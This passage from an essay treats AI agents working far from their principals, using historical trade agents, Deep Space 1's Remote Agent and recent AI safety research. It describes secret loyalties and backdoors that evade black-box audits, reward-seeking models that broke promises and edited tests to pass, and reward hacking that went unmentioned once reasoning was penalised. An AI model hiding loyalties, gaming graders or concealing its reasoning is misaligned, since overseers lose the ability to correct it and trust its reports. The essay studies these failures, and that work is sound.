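In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make a much larger claim based on this kind of reliability. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible to preserve detailed specifications of goals perfectly, far into the future. Institutions built on AGI could then, with high probability, pursue those goals competently for "at least millions, and plausibly trillions, of years". They think such institutions could be so stable that only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action would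 interrupt them.

The arithmetic supports the claim about preservation. Pursuing the goals is harder to guarantee, because it requires AI systems that follow the stored specification, and the principal is still trying to find out whether an agent will. Intelligent action is also a serious exception at Alpha Centauri. Error correction protects the stores from radiation, but the agent maintains them and can rewrite all seven.

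### Identical code, different conduct

Two helpers with the same code can act differently because they receive different inputs. Many language models also choose their words partly at random, so even the same input can lead to different acts. These differences don't mean the code was copied incorrectly. A helper drilling through ice, for example, should behave differently from one refuelling a tug.

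Differences last longer if the copies learn. Suppose two helpers start with the same weights and continue training, one on iron-rich asteroids and one on ice. After a year their weights will differ, and there is no guarantee that only their knowledge of rocks has changed. The designers could freeze the weights and let each helper keep written notes, but the notes would affect what it does.

The site could also reset every helper from the stored original each month. That would limit how far a helper can drift, but it would also erase whatever the helper had learned. If an agent's goals were stored in a separate file, the designers could lock that file and let the rest of the agent keep learning. Nobody knows how to find or build such a file in a trained network, where the same weights may encode both goals and knowledge.

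Copies can conflict even if nothing in them has changed. Suppose two identical helpers share a power plant that breaks down and can then supply only one of them. If their goal is "keep the smelter running", they can agree to switch off whichever is less useful to the smelter. But if each has the goal "keep me running", each has a reason to switch the other off. Comparing their code would reveal no difference, because the word "me" is the same in both but refers to a different machine in each.

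The same would be true of a principal that could copy itself. If an owner on Earth who wants to be rich sent an exact copy of her mind to run the site, the copy would want to be rich itself, so it would have good reason to keep the metal.

### Do copies remove the principal–agent problem?

Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, argued in 2019 that AGI would let companies grow much larger than they can now. Companies spend a great deal on monitoring and auditing workers and settling their disputes, because people have different aims. Dai argued that if the workers were all copies of an AGI aligned with one person, nearly all the costs that come from differing values would disappear. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, made a related case in 2025 for firms staffed by copies.

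Much of this is plausible for the helpers at one site. They would have little reason to hide ore from one another, and none would need a bonus. But Dai's argument starts from an AGI that already serves one particular person. Copying spreads that loyalty to more machines without creating it. If the original wants high sensor readings instead of metal, so do all of its copies, and they may cooperate smoothly in getting them. (Instances of the same models also worked together in the incident of July 2026.)

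The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that communication problems and limited competence would remain. Among a thousand helpers, there are 499,500 pairs that might need to communicate. A signal between the two main stars of Alpha Centauri takes from about an hour and a half to five hours. A helper that misjudges the strength of a beam can still bring down the roof, whatever it wants. Even a perfectly loyal team would have these problems, so they don't count against Dai's claim about values, but a principal would be wrong to expect a site full of copies to act as one mind.

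Self-referring goals are a more direct objection, because they bring back the conflicts of interest that copying was supposed to remove. Copies of an agent that wants to serve Alice all share that goal, but if an agent wants to survive, each copy wants its own survival. A principal that cannot read its agent's goal therefore cannot tell whether the copies will share a goal.

### Whose agent is it?

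In practice, an AI agent has several principals, not just the one considered so far. A developer trains it, another company may host it and write its standing instructions, and a user gives it tasks. Each can expect some obedience, but their interests differ. For example, a user may want the cheapest flight while the host earns a commission on a more expensive one.

At Alpha Centauri, the developer might want data for its next model, the company that owns the transmitter might want its fees, and the owner of the site wants metal. If their instructions conflict and the agent asks them to settle it, the answer will take at least 8.8 years to arrive. They would have to agree before launch on whose orders come first and train the agent accordingly, all of which they could do openly.

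A model can also favour somebody without its developer intending it. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (Kwon et al., 2026) reports that xAI acknowledged this as unintended behaviour that came from the model's knowledge of who had made it.

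Under Kwon and colleagues' narrower definition, a model has a secret loyalty if somebody has intentionally caused it to advance a particular party's interests and the people who run, audit or use it don't know. Some such models would perform one fixed act when a certain signal appears. At the other extreme, a model would continually look for chances to help its hidden principal and decide how to do so. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) lists who might plant a secret loyalty, including a foreign power, an employee of the AI company or another AI system with goals of its own.

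A model that helps train its successors could pass on a loyalty. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes a scenario in which secretly loyal systems take over AI research and tamper with the training of later models to give them the same loyalty. The loyalty would spread through training much as the backdoor in Thompson's compiler spread through compilation, and no equivalent of Wheeler's check is ready to detect it.

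Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested how easily auditors could find a secret loyalty in a language model. They trained small models to favour a particular politician in narrow circumstances and behave normally otherwise. The auditors could only converse with the models, which is known as black-box testing. None of the standard techniques found the loyalty when the auditors did not know whom a model favoured, even if they knew what triggered it. The best technique succeeded in 17% of attempts on one model when the auditors knew the politician, and many techniques never succeeded.

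Screening the training data worked better. When an eighth of the data was meant to plant the loyalty, five of the seven examples that another AI model rated most suspicious were part of the attack. When the share was a thirty-second, one of the three rated most suspicious was. These samples are small, but one confirmed example would be enough to start an investigation. Lamerton and Roger warn that a more skilful attacker could use data that looks harmless, and Kwon and colleagues conclude that reading the data is not enough for the same reason.

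An auditor could also go through a list of suspects, testing whether the model treats each one differently from similar people. This is easier than looking for a wrong goal of any kind, because the auditor knows what sort of thing to look for. But testing 200 suspects in 100 possible circumstances, with 20 trials of each combination, would take 400,000 trials.

Looking inside a model can help auditors find a hidden objective, but not reliably. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an exercise in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams who did not know it to investigate. Anthropic reports that in a later test of this kind, auditors who could read the model's activations as sentences found the hidden motive 12% to 15% of the time without seeing the training data. Without those sentences, they succeeded less than 3% of the time,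 even with other tools for inspecting the model's internals.

*AuditBench* (2026) compared many auditing tools on models with hidden behaviours, and the best ones did not examine the models' internals. Tools that did raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models trained in one way and made almost no difference for models trained in another. Success rates vary so much across these exercises because the hidden behaviours and the auditors' resources vary, so none of the rates shows how often audits would work in general.

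Researchers had also planted the flaws in all these models recently, with a small amount of special training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that it is unclear whether tools that succeed on planted behaviours would do as well on behaviours that arise naturally. A principal should therefore treat a clean audit as modest evidence and put more weight on knowing who had access to the training and what data went into it, which depends on guarding people and buildings on Earth.

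A hidden principal who secretly planted a loyalty in the site agent would, like the rightful owner, be 4.4 light years from it. If the agent drifted, the hidden principal could not correct it, and the site might end up serving neither of them.

### Orders from home

Digital signatures can protect a loyal agent from most forged orders. The principal creates a pair of linked keys, keeps one secret, and builds the other into the agent. The principal signs each order with the secret key, and the agent uses its key to check that the signature matches that exact order. The agent's key can check signatures but not make them, so a thief who took the agent apart would learn nothing useful for forging orders.

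The best known way to forge a signature in a typical modern scheme takes an ordinary computer around 2¹²⁸ steps, or about ten trillion years at a billion billion steps a second. An enemy could still record a genuine order and send it again later, so each order needs a number that the agent accepts only once. A future machine or a mathematical discovery might also break the scheme while the agent is in flight. The principal could not then safely send a replacement scheme by radio, because anyone could forge the signature on the message introducing it. The principal would be wiser to launch the agent with several unrelated schemes and have it require a valid signature from each.

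A signature proves that somebody used the secret key, but not that the right person did. If someone steals the key and signs an order to hand over the site, the order passes every check. The principal can send a warning when it discovers the theft, but the warning travels no faster than the order, so one sent a month after the order arrives at least a month too late.

If an agent waited a year before carrying out any drastic order, the warning would reach it in time, as long as the principal discovered the theft within that year. That wait is short compared with the 8.8 years that every question and answer takes. The principal would need a separate key for the warning, kept somewhere else, or the thief could use the stolen key to cancel the principal's real orders.

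The principal could also divide the authority, for example by giving keys to five people and requiring three signatures for each order. If a thief has an independent 1% chance of getting each key, the chance of getting at least three is about 1 in 100,000. That chance is much higher if all five people work in the same building or use the same software. No arrangement of keys helps if the thief controls the principal's organisation, because the officials will sign the thief's orders.

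An enemy near the site can jam the signal from Earth without any key, so the agent needs a rule for when no signal arrives. If it continues with its last orders, the enemy can block an order to stop. If it stops unless a new signed permit arrives every year, the enemy can shut the site down by jamming the signal for a year. A broken transmitter on Earth could also cause a shutdown this way.

Both rules depend on the agent being loyal. Signatures protect a loyal agent from orders sent by strangers, but a disloyal agent can ignore a genuine order and report that it never arrived.

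## The record of distant traders and spacecraft

Merchants employed agents on the far side of the world long before radio, and space agencies now operate machines that they cannot correct immediately. In both cases we can look at what the agents did out of sight, which we cannot learn from models and proofs.

### The East India Company's servants

In 1600 the English East India Company received a royal monopoly on English trade with Asia. An order from London took six to eight months to arrive, so years could pass before the Company punished a dishonest employee. *Malfeasance and the Foundations for Global Trade* (Erikson and Bearman, 2006) points out that the directors also got most of their news from the people they needed to check. Factors, the merchants who ran the Company's warehouses in Asia, prepared the market reports, and ships' officers carried them home.

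The Company first tried making employees swear not to deal in goods it reserved for itself, and pledge a large sum that they would forfeit if they broke the oath. Edward Barlow, first mate of the *Delight* in 1682, resented both the oath and the bond. He complained that the oath covered everything worth trading, and wrote that people could "let their own consciences be the judge" of how well they had kept it. Barlow later became a captain and traded privately himself.

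Hejeebu (2005), in *Contract Enforcement in the English East India Company*, concludes that the Company's contracts with its servants worked because they could trade on their own account while also trading for the Company, and because the Company could dismiss them. The two probably reinforced each other, since a dismissed servant lost the use of the Company's resources, and with it much of his private profit. Hejeebu also concludes that salaries and bonds posted in advance served little purpose. Like the gold-mine owner, the Company left its agents a rent, but in the form of trading opportunities instead of cash.

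*Job design and the benefits of private trade* (Casas-Arce and Hejeebu, 2004) argues that letting agents trade privately can strengthen incentives and keep out less able applicants when agents care about their reputations. Someone who trades badly gains little from permission to trade. But this selects for skill, which an equally autonomous agent already has.

### Captains who missed the season

Until 1680 the Company also carried goods between Asian ports, a business known as the country trade. It then left this trade to individuals, but still gave officers and seamen part of the hold for their own goods. Captains therefore had a reason to stay in Asia longer than the six months or so that the Company expected. A captain who missed the season for sailing home could spend another year buying in one port and selling in the next. The Company leased its ships and had to pay for delays, which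 probably cost it up to 36% of its profits in a sailing season.

Captains did not record private trade in the Company's books, so Erikson and Bearman looked for it in the routes of 4,572 voyages between 1601 and 1833. They classed a voyage as private trade if the ship stayed in Asia longer than average for its season and returned to a port it had already visited. They did not count simple trips back and forth between two ports, which might have been legitimate freight. By this test, 288 of 1,070 voyages (27%) between 1680 and 1764 were private trade.

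To check the method, they looked at the captains' experience. Private traders had to deal with local officials and customs without the Company's help, so they should have known the regions they visited better than other captains did. The voyages mostly fit this expectation:

| Regions the captain already knew | Voyages | Share classed as private trade |
|---|---|---|
| None | 303 | 26% |
| 1 | 367 | 18% |
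| 2 | 254 | 30% |
| 3 | 105 | 38% |
| 4 or more | 41 | 66% |

Newcomers often missed the season by mistake, which may explain the relatively high figure in the first row. Part of the rise in the lower rows may occur only because a captain who sails through four regions is more likely to pass through one he knows. The 27% is therefore a rough estimate.

The disobedient captains were useful. Erikson and Bearman mapped the links between ports for each four-year period and then removed the private voyages. Without those voyages, the network split into two separate parts in 1712, 1720 and 1728, at the height of private trading. Removing the same number of other voyages to the same destinations always left the network better connected than removing the private ones did. Private traders were also twice as likely as other captains to discover ports that later joined the Company's network.

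Erikson and Bearman argue that this network helped the Company overtake its Dutch rival. The Company's directors had not planned the network, since they kept urging captains to hurry and offered extra pay to those who returned on time. The Dutch company had chosen tighter control and supervised its agents from a single Asian headquarters at Batavia, now Jakarta. But the officials there were themselves distant agents whom the directors had to worry about, and they lived comfortably off the existing trade and failed to open direct trade with China.

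The routes measure connections rather than profits, so we can't use them to determine whether the English Company would have earned more with obedient captains. They also leave out the harm to other people. In November 1752 Henry Kent set sail for Bengal in the *Dragon*. He stopped for months at Madagascar, where he traded guns and alcohol for provisions and slaves. He took 74 enslaved people on board, put down a revolt, and collected 71 more people from another ship, though the Company was not officially in the slave trade at the time. Nobody knows what happened to the people he carried. Kent went on to Madras and Calcutta, doubled back, and missed his season.

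Private trade could benefit the Company because its captains also wanted to profit from Asian trade, and they needed its ships to do so. An agent that pursued high readings from a metal sensor might share no such interest with its principal. It could disobey for decades without producing anything the principal could use.

### The Maghribi traders

The Maghribi traders were Jewish merchants with roots in North Africa who traded around the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. Many of their papers survived in the Geniza, a store of discarded documents in a synagogue in Fustat, now part of Cairo. A merchant in Fustat might send pepper to an agent in Sicily, who could lie about the price or disappear with the money.

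*Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (Greif, 1993) argues that the traders formed a coalition. They shared news about agents in their letters and refused to hire a cheat, even if he had cheated somebody else. An agent therefore had a reason to stay honest as long as he expected to earn more from the whole group over the rest of his career than he could gain by cheating once.

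A hypothetical example shows how much difference the group makes. Suppose an agent holds goods worth 300 dinars and expects to work for another 20 years, but only about three of them for his present merchant. If every trader would refuse to hire him after a theft, he would lose 20 years of extra pay, so, ignoring discounting, 15 dinars a year more than he could earn elsewhere is enough to keep him honest. If only his present merchant would dismiss him, he would lose at most three years of extra pay, so the extra pay would have to be 100 dinars a year. In the deterrence formula, the group's refusal to hire him increases the penalty without anyone being sent to impose it.

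Even merchants who had lost nothing would join the boycott, because a known cheat costs more to keep honest. No other trader will hire him, so he has only his present job to lose. A merchant who took him on would have to pay him 100 dinars a year to keep him honest, compared with 15 for any other agent. In Greif's model, this holds even if the man is by nature no more dishonest than other agents. Each merchant therefore avoids him out of self-interest, and nobody needs to punish a merchant who hires him.

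Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, supports this with individual cases. After Abūn ben Sadaqa of Jerusalem was rumoured to have embezzled another trader's money, he complained that nobody had suffered as much rejection as he had and that no one in the region would go into business with him. Khallūf ben Mūsā of Palermo sold a merchant's pepper cheaply and later got a better price for his own. He had no legal duty to share the difference and was planning to do less business with the merchant, but he shared it anyway. Greif takes this as a sign that Khallūf cared about his reputation in the wider group.

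Abūn eventually cleared himself of the charge but had little success rebuilding his business, which shows that a group that acts on rumour can punish an honest agent as heavily as a thief.

Greif also compares the Maghribis with Genoese merchants, who in his view relied more on courts and on each merchant's own dealings with his agents. About 15% of the content of the Maghribis' letters concerns other traders' conduct, while one study of sixteenth-century Genoese letters found no merchant telling outsiders about a deal. Among the Maghribis, 71% of those who traded repeatedly worked both as merchants and as agents, compared with 21% in Genoa in the mid-twelfth century. An agent who was also a merchant was easier to punish, because other people held his goods and owed him money. When a merchant in Fustat accused his Tunisian agent, Yaḥyā ben Mūsā, of keeping the proceeds of a sale, people who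 owed Yaḥyā money refused to pay him.

### Did the coalition exist?

Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, reject this account. They find that none of Greif's examples shows a coalition and that the traders used the legal system to enforce agreements with distant agents. They accept that some traders formed a network of trusted associates, which helped with informal enforcement.

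Part of the dispute is about translation. Edwards and Ogilvie take one of Abūn's letters to mean that someone had accused him in a court of law. Greif replies that the original word, *majlis*, can mean any hall where people gather, and that Abūn was complaining about gossip.

The other part is about how often the traders went to court. In the main collection of 745 documents, Greif counts at most six court papers that might come from trade disputes, or 0.8%. He also finds 13 legal cases about the estates of agents who died abroad and only six about disputes with agents, although a merchant would hire agents many times and leave only one estate. Edwards and Ogilvie object that Muslim courts wrote in Arabic script, and that papers in that script were less likely to end up in the Geniza. Greif answers that many of them did end up there, and that the traders' letters, which are full of business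 news, hardly mention lawsuits against agents.

In *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders*, Greif describes how his critics' position changed. In 2008 they called the legal system the main way the Maghribis enforced contracts. By 2012 they held that nobody could draw sensible conclusions about the legal system's relative importance. This is one party's account of the dispute, but the remaining disagreement does seem to be mostly about how much weight to give courts versus reputation.

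We can't tell from the number of lawsuits whether courts or reputation kept agents honest. As Greif says, a court may have few cases because it deters cheating or because nobody bothers to use it. The letters are better evidence because they show traders reacting to disputes they had no part in. But they come from only a handful of disputes, and an agent who stayed honest to protect his reputation would rarely have left any record of that motive.

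For a distant principal, both sides describe a similar arrangement, in which the agent wanted future work, money that others owed him, or a good name, and other people could take these away. An agent at Alpha Centauri that can build its own helpers may not want any of these. Copying agents would weaken the system further. In Greif's model, merchants replace a cheat with someone who still has a clean record. If all the available agents are copies of one program, news that one cheated is a reason to doubt them all.

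### What engineers let a spacecraft decide

Most spacecraft carry out lists of commands that people on Earth wrote and checked in advance. The main exception is fault protection, onboard software that detects dangers such as a failing power supply and responds without waiting for orders. Its last resort is usually safe mode, in which the craft stops its planned work, protects its power and communications, and waits for instructions. Engineers have thus delegated the decision to stop much more readily than the decision to carry on.

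In 1999 NASA tried delegating more. Deep Space 1, a probe launched in October 1998 to test twelve new technologies, carried an AI program called Remote Agent. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) describes how it worked. Controllers gave it goals, such as photographing certain asteroids or running the ion engine for some hours. A planner turned these into a timetable. An executive broke the timetable into commands and checked whether they succeeded. A third part, Livingstone, compared sensor readings with a model of the craft to work out what had failed, and recommended a repair. If the executive still could not carry out the timetable, it put the craft into a safe state and requested a new one.

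Remote Agent could choose the order and timing of its acts, but its makers kept much else from it:

- Every message between Remote Agent and the rest of the craft passed through a separate program.
- One command, from Earth or from the craft's own fault protection, could shut Remote Agent off completely.
- Engineers reviewed the commands it issued in rehearsals, and automated checks compared them with the flight rules.
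- It could use only 32 megabytes of memory and up to 45% of the processor.

The mission's managers later told the team not to let the agent switch off the camera, because they worried about the effects on temperature. They also limited the ion engine to about 12 hours so that the probe would still meet an asteroid that July.

The team had trouble testing a program that writes its own plans. The most realistic equipment ran in real time and was in such demand that they could run only ten tests on it in four weeks. They ran most tests on simpler simulators and found most bugs there. Nayak and colleagues count more than 800 bugs in six months, while a later NASA paper gives 100 to 200 over 18 months. Some test assumptions were wrong. The planner's tests allowed at most 20 minutes for the craft to turn, but some real turns took over an hour.

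As the flight approached, the team became reluctant to fix the bugs they found, because every fix changed a program they had already tested. A review board rejected 18 of 66 proposed changes, including six of the last ten. It was often safer to leave a known bug alone and avoid the situations that would trigger it. A principal that finds a flaw in a distant agent faces the same choice, but is less able to control the situations the agent encounters.

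### The deadlock on Deep Space 1

Remote Agent took control on the morning of 17 May 1999. Its planner immediately began searching in a way the team had not seen on the ground. The team later found that the file of asteroid targets on the craft differed from the one used in testing, so the planner was solving a slightly different problem. It still produced a correct plan, and it made a new plan when controllers simulated a camera switch stuck on.

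At about 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the team noticed that Remote Agent had not turned off the ion engine as planned. The craft was healthy, but the executive had stopped making progress. Two of its tasks were each waiting for the other:

1. One task checked a counter to see whether a new event had occurred. The counter had not changed, so the task decided to wait.
2. Before the task began waiting, the event occurred and the counter went up.
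3. The task then went to sleep, waiting for an event it had already missed.
4. The other task was waiting for a signal that only the sleeping task could send.

Programmers call this a deadlock. They can prevent it by putting the check and the wait in a critical section, which nothing else can interrupt. The executive lacked one at this point in its code. The two tasks had gone through the same steps thousands of times in ground tests, but never with the timing that caused the deadlock.

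By late afternoon the team had found the cause. They quickly wrote a correction, but the mission's managers decided not to send it because there was too little time to test it and the deadlock was unlikely to recur. Overnight, the team instead designed and tested a six-hour plan to cover the remaining 30% of the experiment's objectives. When the plan ran on Friday, another program failed to confirm that the ion engine had changed state, so Remote Agent correctly stopped the engine's start-up. It still met the remaining objectives.

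The probe was about 96 million kilometres away, so a signal took a little over five minutes each way. Diagnosis and planning took far longer than the signals. An agent that stalled this way at Alpha Centauri would be stuck for at least 8.8 years unless something at the site could restart it. Copying would also make rare timing errors common. If this one occurred once in 10,000 attempts, a million helpers each making one attempt a day would deadlock about a hundred times daily.

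NASA researchers had found an error of exactly this form two years earlier. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes how they examined another part of the executive in 1997 with SPIN, a model checker. A model checker goes through every order in which a program's tasks could take their steps, including orders that almost never occur in tests. The researchers spent about twelve person-weeks reducing some 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model, and about one more week checking it. They found five errors. In one, a task could miss an event that occurred after it decided to wait but before it started waiting. They recommended a critical section to prevent this.

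But after this check ended, the programmers wrote more code with the same mistake, and that code failed in flight. Havelund and colleagues had set out to evaluate the method. Checking the whole program was not their task, and they lacked the resources to do it.

After the deadlock, the researchers tested whether their tools could have caught it. One group read the code without knowing where the fault was and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. A second group modelled some of these lines, and by Sunday morning the model checker had reported the deadlock. The test was not entirely blind, because members of both groups recognised the pattern from 1997. It does show that a model checker can find an error that thousands of ordinary runs miss, once somebody has chosen the right code to check. The 1997 check did not cover code written later, and a proof about an agent at launch would likewise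 not cover code that the agent wrote afterwards.

### Rovers and probes in 2025 and 2026

Spacecraft now make more decisions than they did in 1999, though each decision is narrow. NASA's DART probe steered itself into a small asteroid in 2022, because controllers could not have guided the last few hours from Earth. On Mars, the Perseverance rover does most of its driving by finding its own way around rocks between waypoints. Perseverance and the older Curiosity rover can both choose rocks from their own pictures and analyse them with a laser. Since 2025, Curiosity has been able to save power by going to sleep when it finishes its work early. In February 2026, Perseverance began using software that works out the rover's position by comparing its panoramas with maps made from orbit.

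Language models have so far had a smaller part in driving the rovers. Claude planned two Perseverance drives from Earth rather than aboard the rover. People still choose where the rovers go, limit what they may do and write their software.

None of this is much evidence about loyalty. A rover has no aims beyond its program, and it could do little to pursue them if it did. When it fails, we learn about mistakes in its instructions or tests, such as the 20-minute turns and the missing critical section. Its successes don't show loyalty either, because it had no interests of its own to put aside.

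The merchants' agents did have such chances, and many took them. Kent could do almost anything he liked on the other side of the world, but only with the Company's ship, and his career depended on bringing it home. Remote Agent had no career or home, but one command could shut it off. An agent running a site at Alpha Centauri would have more freedom than Kent and as few outside ties as Remote Agent, and no merchant or space agency has ever had to rely on an agent like that.

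## Experiments: whom do language-model agents serve?

Language models can already plan, act and delegate on their own for hours at a time. Researchers can put the same model in the same situation hundreds of times, change one of its beliefs, and compare what it does, which the East India Company could not do with a captain.

Developers train much of current models' skill with reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores the model's attempts at tasks. A model trained this way might learn to do what its developers want, or only what it predicts the grader will reward. Like the agents that aim for metal and those that aim for high sensor readings, these two kinds of model behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended.

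*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart. The team, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They measured this by changing those beliefs.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

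Python programmers can put text in single or double quotation marks, and the program runs the same either way. Neither choice is better, so a model's choice can show whose preference it follows. The experiment had three steps:

1. The researchers used a language model to write thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, about a world in which the grader rewards single quotes and users prefer double quotes. They also produced a set with these preferences reversed.
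2. They trained one copy of the model on each set.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared how often each used single quotes.

A model that serves its users would use double quotes in the first world and single quotes in the second, while a reward-seeking model would do the opposite. The documents describe what each party wants but never show a model acting on those wishes, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

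Stating the preferences in the instructions would have been simpler, but it may lead a capable model to suspect a test. When the researchers tried this with GPT-5.5, the model in one run treated the conflict between grader and users as a test and wrote its code the way the users wanted.

The documents must also describe a conflict between the parties' preferences. In early trials, they described only one party's preference. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style. This change didn't reveal whom the model was trying to please.

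To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one the users and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers think its training was too weak to overcome the original model's leaning towards the grader. If so, the method is better at showing how a model has changed than at establishing whom it ultimately serves.

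### Later versions of o3 sided more with the grader

The researchers then applied the method to four versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different stages of one training run. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training, so these versions differ from the o3 that OpenAI released.

They tested three coding styles and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law. Each combination had two sets of documents, so they trained 36 copies of each version of o3.

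On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader, whichever party the grader conflicted with. The results changed much less when the conflict was between two other parties. This makes it unlikely that the later versions were just better at absorbing documents, because that should have affected every pairing. The trend was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

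Because quotation marks are harmless, the researchers also tested a conflict over honesty. In one world, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. In the other, their preferences are reversed. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool and could complete its programming task only by breaking the promise.

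| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded completion roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking the promise and multiplied the late version's by almost 70. In one run, the late version recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that the grader would fail it for an honest admission, then made the promise and broke it. The pattern was similar in a second test, where a model could succeed only by falsifying reports to a regulator.

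The percentages depend partly on the method, so the comparison between the two columns is more reliable than any single figure. For the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, probably because they increased the model's focus on honesty.

The 9% is as worrying for a distant principal as the 87%. A principal that tested only the copy in the last column would have seen a model that nearly always kept its word, without learning that this depended on what the model thought the grader rewarded. An agent at Alpha Centauri will have no grader unless the principal sends one, and the agent could tamper with that grader. An agent that pleased its grader only to avoid being modified has no reason to continue once nobody can modify it.

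It is less clear how an agent that wants the grader's approval for its own sake would behave without a grader. *Physics of RL*, an essay on how training selects for such motives, suggests that the agent might behave perfectly well if it asked itself what a good grader would reward in its situation. It might also behave very badly, and the principal could not predict which from its record under a grader.

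Training a model to cheat seems to strengthen its tendency to follow the grader's preferences. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two open models on programming tasks until they learned to pass by editing the tests. Højmark and colleagues measured how far each model's choice of coding style moved towards the grader's preference. The average shift rose from 33 percentage points before this training to 86 after it for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models seem to have learned a broader habit of pleasing the grader as well as how to edit tests.

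*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may not have made it reward-seeking. But Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a negative result on a new model could also come from a poor set-up. Their evidence about o3 comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. It shows that training can move a model's loyalty towards the grader, but not how often this happens.

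### Why varied training might favour pleasing the grader

A model could score well without thinking about its grader by learning a separate habit for each kind of task, such as always checking the units in physics problems. Whether it learns such habits or a general strategy may depend on how varied its training is.

Suppose a developer can train a model for 1,000 rounds. If every round uses the same kind of task, the model practices a habit suited to that task 1,000 times. If the developer spreads the rounds evenly over 100 kinds of task, the model practices each task-specific habit only ten times. It also practices a general strategy, such as working out what the grader will check, ten times on each kind of task. But if a tenth of what it learns about the strategy on the other tasks carries over, that adds the equivalent of 99 rounds, for a total of 109 on each kind of task.

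*Physics of RL* models this competition mathematically. More variety in the tasks makes reward-seeking more likely to win if thinking about the grader gives a model an advantage at the start and this skill carries over between tasks at least as well as the local habits do. The less inclined the model is to think about its grader initially, the more variety is needed for reward-seeking to win.

The essay calls several of its own assumptions unrealistic. For example, it treats each attempt as either reward-seeking or not, and it assumes that getting better at a task by habit doesn't help a model that is thinking about the grader. One reader objected that thinking about the grader might depend on skill at the particular task, in which case a model would do better to spend its effort on that skill. Another suggested that motives tied to a particular kind of task might make the best strategies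 for that task easier to find.

In December 2026, Apollo Research published a more general framework in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, which Teun van der Weij wrote with colleagues there and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The framework describes mathematically why a trait becomes more or less common during training, and the team verified it on several training pipelines. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

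This creates a difficulty for a principal preparing an agent for an unexplored star system. The agent needs varied training to handle surprises, but that variety may also teach it to look for whoever is scoring it.

The outcome isn't inevitable. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that training could favour about equally, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. Developers can also use inoculation prompting, in which they tell the model during training that a certain shortcut is acceptable, so that taking it doesn't teach the model to disobey instructions. Højmark and colleagues regard this as a partial remedy, because models trained this way can still behave badly in other situations.

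### Can a principal read loyalty in an agent's reasoning?

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and the late version of o3 sometimes wrote that it was going to deceive its supervisor. A principal might hope to find disloyalty by reading this reasoning.

Google found by accident that training can make a model's written reasoning less informative (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026). In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for reward hacking (scoring well by a shortcut the developers didn't intend) also applied to the model's written reasoning. Over the run, words connected with hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

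Someone who relied on the written reasoning would therefore have missed about one shortcut in nine at the start and more than one in three at the end. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

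Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, present the episode as a reason Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. They also report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, although in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training.

Written reasoning can be incomplete even without such a penalty. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 reasoned openly about the grader in 30% to 32% of runs, but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. Højmark and colleagues also cite an Anthropic finding about Claude Opus 4.8. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, the model's internal activity showed signs of thinking about a grader, though neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned one.

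Some models can also control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini 3.1 Pro is very good at this, and that nobody knew when Google released it because the relevant test didn't exist yet.

If an agent writes "I will deceive my supervisor", its principal has a good reason not to launch it. The absence of such statements is much weaker evidence of loyalty, especially if the developers trained the agent not to make them. The most useful step a principal can take is to leave the agent's reasoning out of the scoring, so that the agent has less incentive to hide anything there.

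### Staged conflicts and loyalty to other agents

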